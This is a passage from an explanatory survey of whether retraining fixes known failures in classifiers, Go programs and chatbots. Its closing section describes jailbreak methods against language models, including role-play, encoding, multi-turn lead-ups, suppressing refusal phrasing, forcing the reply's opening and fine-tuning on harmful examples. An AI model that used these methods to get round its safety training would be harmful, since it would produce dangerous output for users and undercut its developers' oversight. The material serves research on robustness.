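where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, α measures how much of the signal survives the shift, and γ how much the noise grows. In their illustration α/γ is 0.7. A classifier with an ordinary error rate of 10% would then have an error rate of about 18.5% on the shifted data. At an ordinary error rate of 1% the shifted rate would be 5.2%, and at 0.1% it would be 1.5%. Two extra nines on ordinary pictures would cut errors on the shifted ones about twelvefold instead of a hundredfold. General improvement would reduce both kinds of failure, but the unfamiliar pictures would make up a growing share of those that remained.

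Miller and colleagues left open whether raising ordinary accuracy is the best way to improve accuracy on unfamiliar data. They found that the two were correlated, but most of their models had no training aimed at unfamiliar data, so the result does not rule out a targeted method that works better. On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the line relating the two accuracies was different for models first trained on ImageNet than for models trained only on wildlife, possibly because ImageNet contains more varied viewpoints.

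There were also clear exceptions. Models that were about 95% accurate on breast tissue slides from familiar hospitals ranged from 50%, the level of chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. With Gaussian noise, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures. This makes their results easier to reconcile with those of Geirhos and colleagues, who found the worst failures with a similar kind of pixel noise. Neither ordinary accuracy nor training on other distortions reliably predicts a model's accuracy under such noise.

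### Backgrounds and watermarks

A classifier takes a shortcut when it relies on something that often appears with an object in the training pictures but is not part of it. In ImageNet, many photographs of cardboard cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently from the websites of carton factories. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that classifiers had learned to treat such a watermark as a sign of a carton. When they added a similar watermark to every test picture, the overall accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

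The UrbanCars dataset was built to test what happens when a model has several shortcuts. Each picture shows a car against a background, with another object beside it. The classifier has to decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In training, 95% of urban cars had an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% had an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars had country backgrounds and country objects, such as cows, equally often. The background and the object both matched the car in about 90% of the pictures, only one matched in 9.5%, and neither matched in 0.25%.

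Li and colleagues then applied four known methods for removing a shortcut. These methods need labels that describe the shortcut in each picture, and developers often have labels for one shortcut but not another. The table gives results for one of the four methods, which learns a separate classifier for each value of the labelled cue. The last three columns show how many percentage points accuracy was above or below the overall figure when a cue was misleading.

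| Labels used | Overall accuracy | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | 94.7% | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Object | 94.2% | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Both | 89.0% | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |

Removing the background shortcut more than doubled the damage from a misleading object, and removing the object shortcut more than doubled the damage from a misleading background. All four methods increased the damage from the other shortcut, whichever one they removed, by factors ranging from 1.2 to 3.9.

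The repair also raised the overall error rate, measured on a mix of pictures like the training set, where misleading cues are rare. With labels for the background alone, the rate was 5.3%, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training. A developer who released this version would receive more than twice as many complaints as before, although the model had become much better at the rare pictures in which both cues mislead.

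Without labels, some methods guess which pictures contain a shortcut, usually from an ordinary model's early mistakes. Li and colleagues found that the result could depend on when the method guessed, because ordinary training picked up the background shortcut first and the object shortcut slightly later. When one method used a model trained for a single pass through the data, it reduced the background gap to 4.2 points but widened the object gap to 24.7. With two passes, the background gap was 21.5 points and the object gap was 6.8.

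The effect was much weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars, a dataset that Li and colleagues had designed to contain two strong shortcuts. On ImageNet, training with added watermarks reduced the accuracy lost to a watermark from 25.4 points to 5.8, while the measured reliance on backgrounds grew only from 5.19 points to 5.34. Training against reliance on texture increased the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 points to 36, but ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the difference is three pictures.

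Larger models with more training data were generally less sensitive to the watermark. One trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures lost only 3.1 points. It still gained 18 points on cartons, so the extra data had reduced its reliance on the shortcut without removing it. Li and colleagues designed a method to handle several shortcuts together. It brought all three gaps on UrbanCars below 6 points, with an overall accuracy of 96.7%, but it requires developers to know in advance which shortcuts to remove.

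### Why removing one shortcut can expose another

In 2025, *MiMu* (2025), which proposes another method for removing several shortcuts, still described the way they interact as unknown. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, has since explained the effect with a simple model in which each cue casts a weighted vote. The object itself votes for the right answer with weight s₀. Shortcut j has weight sⱼ and votes for the right answer when it agrees with the label and against it when it doesn't. The classifier is right if

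M = s₀ + (sum of sⱼ over shortcuts that agree) − (sum of sⱼ over shortcuts that mislead)

is greater than zero. In one version of the model, the weight is the logarithm of the odds that the cue is right, so a background that matches the object 95% of the time has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If developers train on copies of each picture with random backgrounds, the background loses its vote.

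Suppose a classifier gives a car a weight of 2, its background 1.5 and the object beside it 2.5. It subtracts the weight of any misleading cue and is right when the score is positive. When only the object misleads, the score is 2 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1, so the classifier is right because of the background. If developers remove the background's weight, the score falls to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the classifier fails on a picture it used to get right. When both cues mislead, the same change raises the score from −2 to −0.5, but the classifier still fails. Removing the object's weight instead would have kept every score at 0.5 or above, even with the background's weight unchanged.

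Alavi proved that in this model accuracy on the worst combination of cues never falls as developers remove more shortcuts, although accuracy on other combinations can fall. Developers need to remove only enough shortcuts for the object to outweigh all those that remain, and the quickest way is to start with the heaviest. Li and colleagues' results fit this account. In all eight of their tests with labels for one shortcut, the gap for pictures with two misleading cues shrank while the gap for the unlabelled shortcut grew.

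The proofs apply to linear classifiers, so Alavi also tested deep networks. In one experiment, Alavi added eight artificial marks, such as coloured borders, to pictures of cats and dogs. Each mark was a clue to the right answer. Training the network to ignore four of the marks reduced its accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures in which only some of the other four pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy fell significantly on 11 of 15 such combinations and improved on none. Geirhos and colleagues had found that training on eight kinds of picture barely improved accuracy on another kind of noise, whereas here training against four shortcuts made the remaining ones more harmful.

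The side effects were milder for bird photographs in which the background and a watermark served as shortcuts. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures with a misleading watermark, but raised accuracy on the worst combination from 66.5% to 93.4%. Most developers would accept that trade-off, but a repair like this still changes the rates of other failures, so Bishop and Bloomfield's bound does not apply to it.

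Shortcuts that support each other are also hard to find. When a network relied on eight marks at once, changing one of them seldom altered its answer because the other seven outweighed it. In three of five runs, a test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts. A test that measured changes in the network's internal score found all eight. A developer who tests suspected shortcuts one at a time and checks only whether the answer changes could wrongly rule them all out.

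Alavi's own repair method worked well with exact edits, raising accuracy on the worst combination in UrbanCars from 20.0% after ordinary training to 94.1%. When the method generated its own edits with an image editor, accuracy reached 72.0%. Many of those edits failed to change the intended cue, and on a dataset of celebrity faces the generated edits gave no improvement. To repair a failure, the method needed pictures in which the cause was absent, as well as knowledge of the cause.

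### Attacks on individual pixels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. To measure how well a classifier resists such attacks, researchers fix a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and may change. In the most common threat model for CIFAR-10, the attacker knows all of the network's weights and can change each of the 3,072 colour values in a picture by at most 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. This limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where δ is the change to the picture and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value.

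High accuracy on normal pictures does not protect a classifier against adversarial attacks. The undefended network listed by RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, classifies 94.78% of normal test pictures correctly, but none of them after an attack. This does not contradict Miller and colleagues' theory, which assumes that the shift in the data does not depend on the particular model. An attacker who knows the model can choose the shift that lowers its accuracy most.

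The standard defence is adversarial training, which automates the cycle of finding a failure and patching it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write its aim as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, y is the correct label, L is the loss (the network's error), and E is the average over the training pictures. The inner part searches for the most damaging change to each picture. It usually takes ten small steps, each in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and after each step it trims any change that exceeds the limit. The outer part then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. The search makes each training step take about nine times as much computation.

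Patches of this kind carry over to new pictures. On RobustBench, a network trained in this way in 2018 correctly classifies 44.04% of test pictures under attack, although none of them were in its training set. This figure, called robust accuracy, is a much stricter measure than accuracy in normal use. Accidental noise would very rarely match the exact pattern an attacker computes, so a robust accuracy of 44% does not mean that the network would fail on 56% of pictures in normal use.

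### Signs of a common cause

In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli and others computed a single faint pattern for each of several networks and found that adding it to photographs changed the network's answer for most of them. One pattern that works on thousands of unrelated pictures is good evidence that the failures share a cause, because if each adversarial example came from a separate flaw near one picture, an attacker would need a different pattern for every picture.

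Adversarial examples also transfer: a picture altered to fool one network often fools another that was trained separately. Knight and Leveson's programs failed on the same inputs too, but mostly on cases the programmers found difficult. The altered pictures look easy to people, so the networks must fail on them because of something they share, such as their data or the way they learn. Jailbreaks can transfer between language models in a similar way.

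In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and others proposed that the shared cause lies in the data. Pictures contain faint patterns that help predict the category but people do not notice. A network trained only for accuracy will use them, and an attacker can change them without changing what a person sees.

To test this, they slightly altered a picture of, say, a dog until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They built a training set this way, so nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on this set did far better than chance on unaltered pictures. It could only have learned to recognise cats from the slight alterations, so these must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

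If Ilyas and others are right, an adversarial example is a failure by human standards but follows from something the network learned correctly. Fixing one example at a time would achieve little, because the pattern behind it would still help classify ordinary pictures and training would keep reinforcing it.

### Geometry, data or crowded representations

Other researchers have attributed adversarial examples to irregularities in the boundary between categories, or to the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, where many tiny changes can add up to a large one. A more recent explanation is superposition. A network represents concepts as directions in the space of its internal activity, and it often represents more concepts than that space has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one concept slightly activates others.

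Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the network's reading of concept j as

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ·(vⱼ·vᵢ)

where aᵢ is the strength of concept i, vᵢ is its direction, the sum covers all the other concepts, and vⱼ·vᵢ is the overlap between two directions. On natural pictures few concepts are active at once, so the sum stays small. But suppose "cat" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 other concepts. An attacker who raises each of them by only 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "cat", as much as a real cat might.

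Stevinson and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which the network had to squeeze many categories through a narrow layer. A standard search found almost the same attacks as the formula predicted, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 is identical). The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of concepts became more alike. Networks trained on similar data tend to arrive at similar arrangements, which would explain why attacks transfer between them.

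This task is also evidence that attacks do not require hidden predictive patterns. Each input value counted as evidence for only one category, and Stevinson and colleagues recalculated the correct answer after every attack, so the errors came from how the network compressed its inputs. They showed that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. They also found the predicted structure in image classifiers to which they had added a narrow layer.

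Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the stronger claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, they found that more superposition generally made networks easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. For a real image classifier, they had only indirect evidence. A tool that breaks a network's activity into separate concepts worked better on adversarially trained versions, as expected if those versions had less superposition. Nobody can yet change the amount of superposition in a full-sized network without changing anything else, so the main claim remains untested in such networks.

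Gorton and Lewis also think that superposition can explain the experiment with mislabelled pictures. They suggest that the faint alterations activate mixtures of concepts that are useful in their own right, and that a new network can learn from those mixtures. The two explanations would then be compatible, but they suggest different repairs. If the cause is predictive patterns in the data, developers have to stop the network from using information that helps it. If the cause is crowding, they could give the network more room or have it represent fewer concepts. Either repair could make a network of a given size less accurate, so a loss of accuracy after adversarial training does not favour either explanation.

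### From one kind of perturbation to another

If these failures have a common cause, training against one kind of attack might also protect against others. Tramèr and Boneh tested this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). A threat model can limit the largest change to any single value, the sum of the sizes of the changes (the ℓ₁ norm), or the square root of the sum of their squares (the ℓ₂ norm). These limits allow very different attacks. With an ℓ₂ limit of 0.5, for example, an attacker can change one colour value by half its full range, which is 16 times the usual limit on single values.

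Tramèr and Boneh found that defences against one kind of perturbation offered no guarantee against another and sometimes made the model more vulnerable to it. They proved that some trade-off between robustness to different kinds is unavoidable in a simple statistical setting. None of the networks they trained against several kinds at once were as robust as networks trained against each kind separately. Adversarial training therefore carries over well to new pictures but not to new kinds of change. Geirhos and colleagues found much the same for training on noise.

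*Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that attacked ten networks from RobustBench under several limits, whereas RobustBench ranks them under only one. It reports that the additional attacks exposed worst-case failures that tests under a single limit had missed.

Some defences also do well against standard attacks without removing the weakness. MeanSparse scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses as its standard test. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered this to 73.10%, and an earlier network's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under a stronger test. A defence can make damaging changes harder to find without making them rarer, and in that case its score overstates its robustness until someone improves the search.

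### The cost of further robustness

As of April 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 was 73.71%, which Bartoldson and colleagues reached in 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, still ranks their network first. The best listed defence fails on 26% of test pictures, down from 56% for the 2018 network, so six years of work by many research groups improved robust accuracy by about a third of a nine.

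Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated what further progress would cost. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial pictures and fitted the loss under attack with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and A, B, α, β and E are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E does not, so it sets a floor, and poorer artificial pictures raise that floor. The formula helped them to divide a computing budget between the size of the network and the amount of data. One of their networks beat the previous record by about one percentage point with the same amount of computing and less than a third as many weights.

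The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computing developers use. People scored about the same on the attacked pictures. To match them, a network would need roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations in training, or about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. The record network used a little over 10^21, so reducing the failure rate from 26% to 10%, a gain of less than half a nine, would take almost a billion times as much computing.

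Extrapolating over nine orders of magnitude is risky, and the estimate assumes that training methods do not improve. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend looking for better algorithms instead of just scaling up. The comparison with people is also rough. The participants were three members of the research team, who looked only at the 2,629 pictures the network misclassified, and the calculation assumes that they would have classified all the others correctly. The attacks were also designed to fool the network rather than people.

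The study did show that part of the remaining failure rate comes from the test. In 727 of the 2,629 pictures, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer clearly applied, and some of them looked like a different animal. Excluding all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. But the network then fails almost six times as often as people do, up from a little under three times.

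Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. The record network classifies 93.68% of them correctly, only about one point less than the undefended network on RobustBench, but that undefended network is old and fairly weak. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses an ordinary classifier with 99.44% accuracy as its reference, and the record network makes about eleven times as many mistakes as that classifier. Part of this difference comes from the design of the networks, but *VanillaBench* still found that robust networks were substantially less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. Some robust networks matched the reference, but only under a limit on the ℓ₂ norm.

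## Go programs retrained against a known weakness

Among the cases considered here, the board game Go is the cleanest test of whether retraining can fix a known weakness. Attacks on image classifiers can be hard to score, and defending against them tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. Go avoids both problems because its rules are fixed, every game has a winner, and a program can in principle play well against both ordinary and adversarial opponents. Developers can also generate as many training games as their computing resources allow.

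The programmer David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and it was the strongest open-source Go program when researchers began attacking it. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a list of promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search then plays out those moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move, and a 2023 version needs only about 64 to be better than any human. KataGo learns by playing itself. The network is trained to predict the eventual winner and the moves that the search preferred, which makes the next round of search stronger.

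### A weak player that beats a strong one

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but could not read the network's weights. It started from random play and played against stronger versions of KataGo as it improved.

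The first attacker took only 20 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is a day's work by one V100 graphics processor). It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on a technicality of the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues fixed this one fault in the conventional way, with a few lines of code that forbid KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games it played.

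They then trained a second attacker against the repaired program and found a much deeper weakness. The training took 2,223 GPU-days, about a hundred times as many as for the first attacker. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying the last empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a closed loop of stones. The attacker then surrounds the loop from the outside. KataGo could save the loop by capturing the small group in the middle, as a novice can easily learn to do. Instead, it typically puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it loses the loop, often until the last move.

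This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, a search that would take a powerful home computer over an hour each move. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs.

Without further training, it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but an opponent this weak would normally win none. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the attack from the game records and beat a KataGo program on a public server in more than 90% of games. He won even after giving it nine free stones. With that head start, a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

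### Training on chosen positions

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players sent in new examples. KataGo's training took roughly 18,000 GPU-days between December 2022 and May 2024, so the patch itself probably took well under 100 GPU-days.

By May 2023, retraining had protected KataGo from the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against it at 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained that attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different loop of stones.

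In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against later versions of KataGo. After a further 1,098 GPU-days of training, a cyclic attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. A separate run found a "gift" attack, which involves no loop and gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May 2024 the cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to zero in 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which won 75% of games against the May 2024 network. They started from the May 2023 attacker and needed only 293 more GPU-days of training.

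The extra compute needed to break each successive patch therefore fell from 1,155 GPU-days to 1,098 and then to 293, although the defence had accumulated more than twice as much training on cyclic positions. Part of the drop was due to luck. Tseng and colleagues think the second attacker was slow because of its long training schedule and because it had settled on an unusually narrow version of the trick. Still, these figures give no sign that the weakness was becoming harder to find.

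### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried to keep training against new attacks until none were left. Starting from the undefended 2022 network, they trained the defender against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved defender, and repeated this nine times. In each round, 18% of the defender's games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. The last column of the table gives the most search the defender used while the attacker was training, which roughly indicates how far the attacker progressed.

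| Round | Defender's training (GPU-days) | Attacker's training (GPU-days) | Most search faced (visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The nine repairs took 282 GPU-days in total, while finding the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as many. With a moderate amount of search, each defender soon beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games, and it stayed resistant to earlier attackers.

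The attackers of rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against anything but the weakest search. The ninth attacker, which trained for longer than most, beat the current defender and every earlier one, even at 4,096 visits. Those three attackers had probably got stuck on poor versions of the trick while better ones were available. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a repair worked, as with the image classifiers whose scores fell under a stronger search.

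The ninth attacker took about four times as much training as the first, even though its defender used half as much search, so the patches did make the defender harder to attack. But the researchers stopped rounds at different points, and part of the training in round 4 was due to a poor training schedule, so it is unclear from these figures whether the training needed for an attack was growing by a steady factor, which would eventually make attacks infeasible, or levelling off.

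Two further attackers, trained without access to the intermediate defenders, provide a more independent test of the patches. One won over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original attacker needed to learn to exploit the undefended network. At this low level of search, nine rounds of patching had not increased the compute needed to beat KataGo. The patches helped a great deal when KataGo searched more, and neither attacker won more than about 5% of games at 4,096 visits.

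The defence also weakened the program in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original network won 66% of its games against the network retrained for nine rounds.

### A different architecture

KataGo's network was convolutional, like most image classifiers of its time. Most of its layers combined information only from neighbouring points, so it took many layers to relate one end of a large group to the other. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on big loops. A vision transformer might not have this problem, because its layers can relate any two parts of the board directly.

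Tseng and colleagues spent 563 GPU-days training a transformer from scratch by self-play. It was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search, but at 32,768 visits they judged it as strong as the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After about 400 GPU-days of further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

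The table collects the newly trained attackers' win rates against all three defences.

| Defended network | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | | 65% | 27% |
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | | |
| Chosen positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, ninth attacker | | 59% | 42% |
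| Nine rounds | Cyclic, first newcomer | 81% | 4% | |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, second newcomer | 91% | 5% | |
| Transformer | Cyclic | | | 78% |

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The original attacker won 24% of games against it and 70% against a purely convolutional network of similar size. But both networks were small and trained on human games, every test game began from one of 24 prepared positions, and nobody trained a new attacker against the mixed network. KataGo's first patch had also seemed to work when tested against the original attacker.

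### One error or many?

All but one of the new attacks in the table are cyclic, which suggests a common cause, but the count overstates the evidence for one. Most of these attackers began as copies of earlier cyclic attackers, so training gave them little incentive to find a different kind of attack. Only two started from an early version that had not yet learned cyclic attacks. One of them still found a cyclic attack, and the other found the gift attack.

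Wu's own experiments are better evidence. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by the player RobertJasiek, Wu described changing positions one detail at a time and checking the network's prediction of who would own each point at the end. The large error appeared when an added stone closed a group into a loop, but not when the group merely surrounded enemy stones or when he changed the surrounded stones in ways that should not affect the outcome. Wu had found the same misjudgement in Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo around 2020 or 2021, well before anyone trained an attacker to exploit it. He added that his explanation was "definitely" not proven.

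Wang and colleagues found something similar inside the network. Its activity on a position containing a loop differed strongly, in a few channels of one layer, from its activity on a position with one stone changed and no loop. Training on cyclic positions changed those channels much as breaking the loop did.

The later attacks also worked on earlier versions of KataGo. An attacker trained against the ninth defender also beat the first defender, so the weaknesses it exploited had been there from the start and no repair had removed them. This differs from the image classifiers in which removing one shortcut made another more harmful.

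So the cyclic attacks probably share a cause, but training on examples of one attack does not remove that cause. A person would see them as a single failure mode, and someone who knows how to beat one can almost certainly beat the rest, but for the network they behave like many separate failure modes. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by Tseng and colleagues, KataGo's developer listed some of the ways loops differ: their size, how solidly they are connected, whether they contain a safe internal space, whether the group inside is alive, and how many empty points each group has left. Ordinary fights vary in as many ways, but self-play explores those fights thoroughly and seldom produces a loop.

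The gift attack has a different immediate cause. Most rules of Go forbid a player to recreate an earlier board position. KataGo gives up two stones as if it could capture one in return, but here the rule forbids the recapture. KataGo's developer found that changing the rule did not change the network's predictions for these positions. In almost every other position the rule makes no difference, and the same shape is usually harmless. In both weaknesses, then, the network relies on a habit that almost never hurts it in self-play. Even so, a year of training on loops left the gift weakness open, while adding examples of the gift itself stopped that attacker completely. Whether a new gift attacker could get around the repair is unknown, because Tseng and colleagues started their next attacker from a cyclic one.

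### Would more of the same training work?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences generalise too inefficiently and that the training games are not varied enough. They suspect that self-play is to blame, because training only against its own style of play may never expose a program's mistakes. They argue that if patching fails in a game as self-contained as Go, it will probably be harder still in more open-ended applications.

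Their results don't rule out a more optimistic view, which they partly share. Wang and colleagues had thought it plausible that much more adversarial training would make exploiting KataGo take an impractical amount of compute, and nobody has tried it on that scale. The defence training in the nine-round experiment took 282 GPU-days, little more than 1% of the compute used to train the original network. Since defending against a known attack takes little compute, Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might be sufficient, if someone found a faster way to generate them.

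Wu is doubtful because there are so many kinds of loop. Most would hardly ever occur in ordinary play, but an attacker can steer the game towards whichever kind still works. Suppose loops differ in ten features with two possibilities each, which makes 1,024 kinds. A defence that handled 99% of them would leave about ten, and an attacker needs only one. Patching could cut the failure rate on randomly chosen loops a hundredfold and barely affect the result against a determined opponent. The optimistic reading therefore requires the network to eventually learn the general concept, after which the remaining failures would disappear together. That has not happened so far, but learning curves can stay flat for a long time before a network learns a rule.

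Another proposal is to replace self-play with training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of such methods in a different two-player game. Most of the players trained this way were harder to exploit than one trained without these methods, but a newly trained attacker still learned to beat each of them more than half the time.

### Later versions of KataGo

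In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. But he calls the problem "still unsolved" because the network still fails on some configurations with a large enough loop.

KataGo has changed considerably since Tseng and colleagues attacked it. According to its update log, it gained a larger network in May 2024, which they did not test, and switched in August 2026 to transformers, which are stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The log contains no mention of cyclic positions, and nobody appears to have published an attack on the new networks. Tseng and colleagues did defeat a transformer they had trained themselves, but it was much weaker than KataGo's and had no special training on cyclic positions, so its defeat is weak evidence of how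 KataGo's would fare. Finding out would require training a new attacker against KataGo's transformers, because every defence so far has done well against the old attackers.

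## Patching language models against jailbreaks

The companies that run chatbots are in much the same position as KataGo's developer. They train a language model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Someone then finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the forbidden answer anyway, and the company patches the model. But these companies face attackers who may want to do real harm, and they can put filters around the model as well as retrain it.

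Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Red-teamers may be a company's staff, government testers, outsiders working for a bounty, or programs that generate attacks.

### How testers score an attack

Testers usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden output. They apply an attack to each harmful request on a list and have a judge, usually another language model, read the replies. The result depends heavily on the judge. A simple judge counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if the reply is useless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a stricter judge, which checks each reply against a list of topics that a useful answer would cover.

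The number of times testers try each prompt also matters, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected ten replies to every prompt and scored each reply from 0 to 1. They call the average score the jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success. A prompt that works one time in ten has a strength of about 0.1, but the chance that at least one of ten replies is harmful is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The second figure is more relevant to an attacker who can try again.

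A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most of the harmful requests on a given subject. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at 75%. Other testers use different thresholds, so their counts of universal jailbreaks are not directly comparable.

Attackers may wrap a request in fiction or role-play, disguise or encode it, lead up to it over several messages, or use a program to search for text that defeats the model's refusal. Timm and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI sorted mostly public methods into 67 building blocks with more than 100 million valid combinations. As with the billion possible interactions among a car's subsystems, this number does not measure how many separate weaknesses a model has.

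### Three proposed causes

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes of successful jailbreaks. The first is conflicting objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean failing at the other two. The second is that safety training covers far fewer kinds of text than the model's general training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

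They tested the first idea by reversing the part of an attack that was supposed to create the conflict. An attack that discouraged the usual wording of a refusal worked on 25% of the test requests to GPT-4, and the reversed version worked on none. They tested the second idea by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not understand requests in a certain encoding. GPT-4 understood them and gave harmful answers to about a third, so its new skill came with a new weakness. Wei and colleagues could not examine how the companies had trained these models, so their evidence for both causes is indirect.

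Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed a third cause, that refusal depends on the first few words of a reply. On 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies with one of two stock phrases. Before safety training, the same model gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when the researchers started its replies with a short apology and refusal.

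Safety training can therefore succeed by changing little more than the opening. The probability of a harmful reply is

P(reply) = P(opening)·P(rest, given the opening)

and training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. If an attacker then gets the model past the opening by some other means, the second factor is almost as high as before. Qi and colleagues found the same weakness when they retrained the model on 100 harmful examples. Six small updates raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the updates changed the first few tokens most. In another experiment, standard retraining on harmful examples raised the rate to 88.9%, but a method that held the first five tokens close to their original behaviour kept it at 4.6%.

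The three causes could all operate at once, but they have different implications for patches.

| Proposed cause | Likely effect of patching one attack | Repair that should reach further |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness conflicts with refusal | Similar prompts fail, but the model may also refuse harmless ones | Build safety into training from the start |
| Safety training covers too few kinds of input | Nearby inputs become safe, while new abilities open new gaps | Make safety training and filters as broad as the model's abilities |
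| Refusal depends on the first words | Other ways of changing the opening still work | Train the model to stop partway through a harmful reply |

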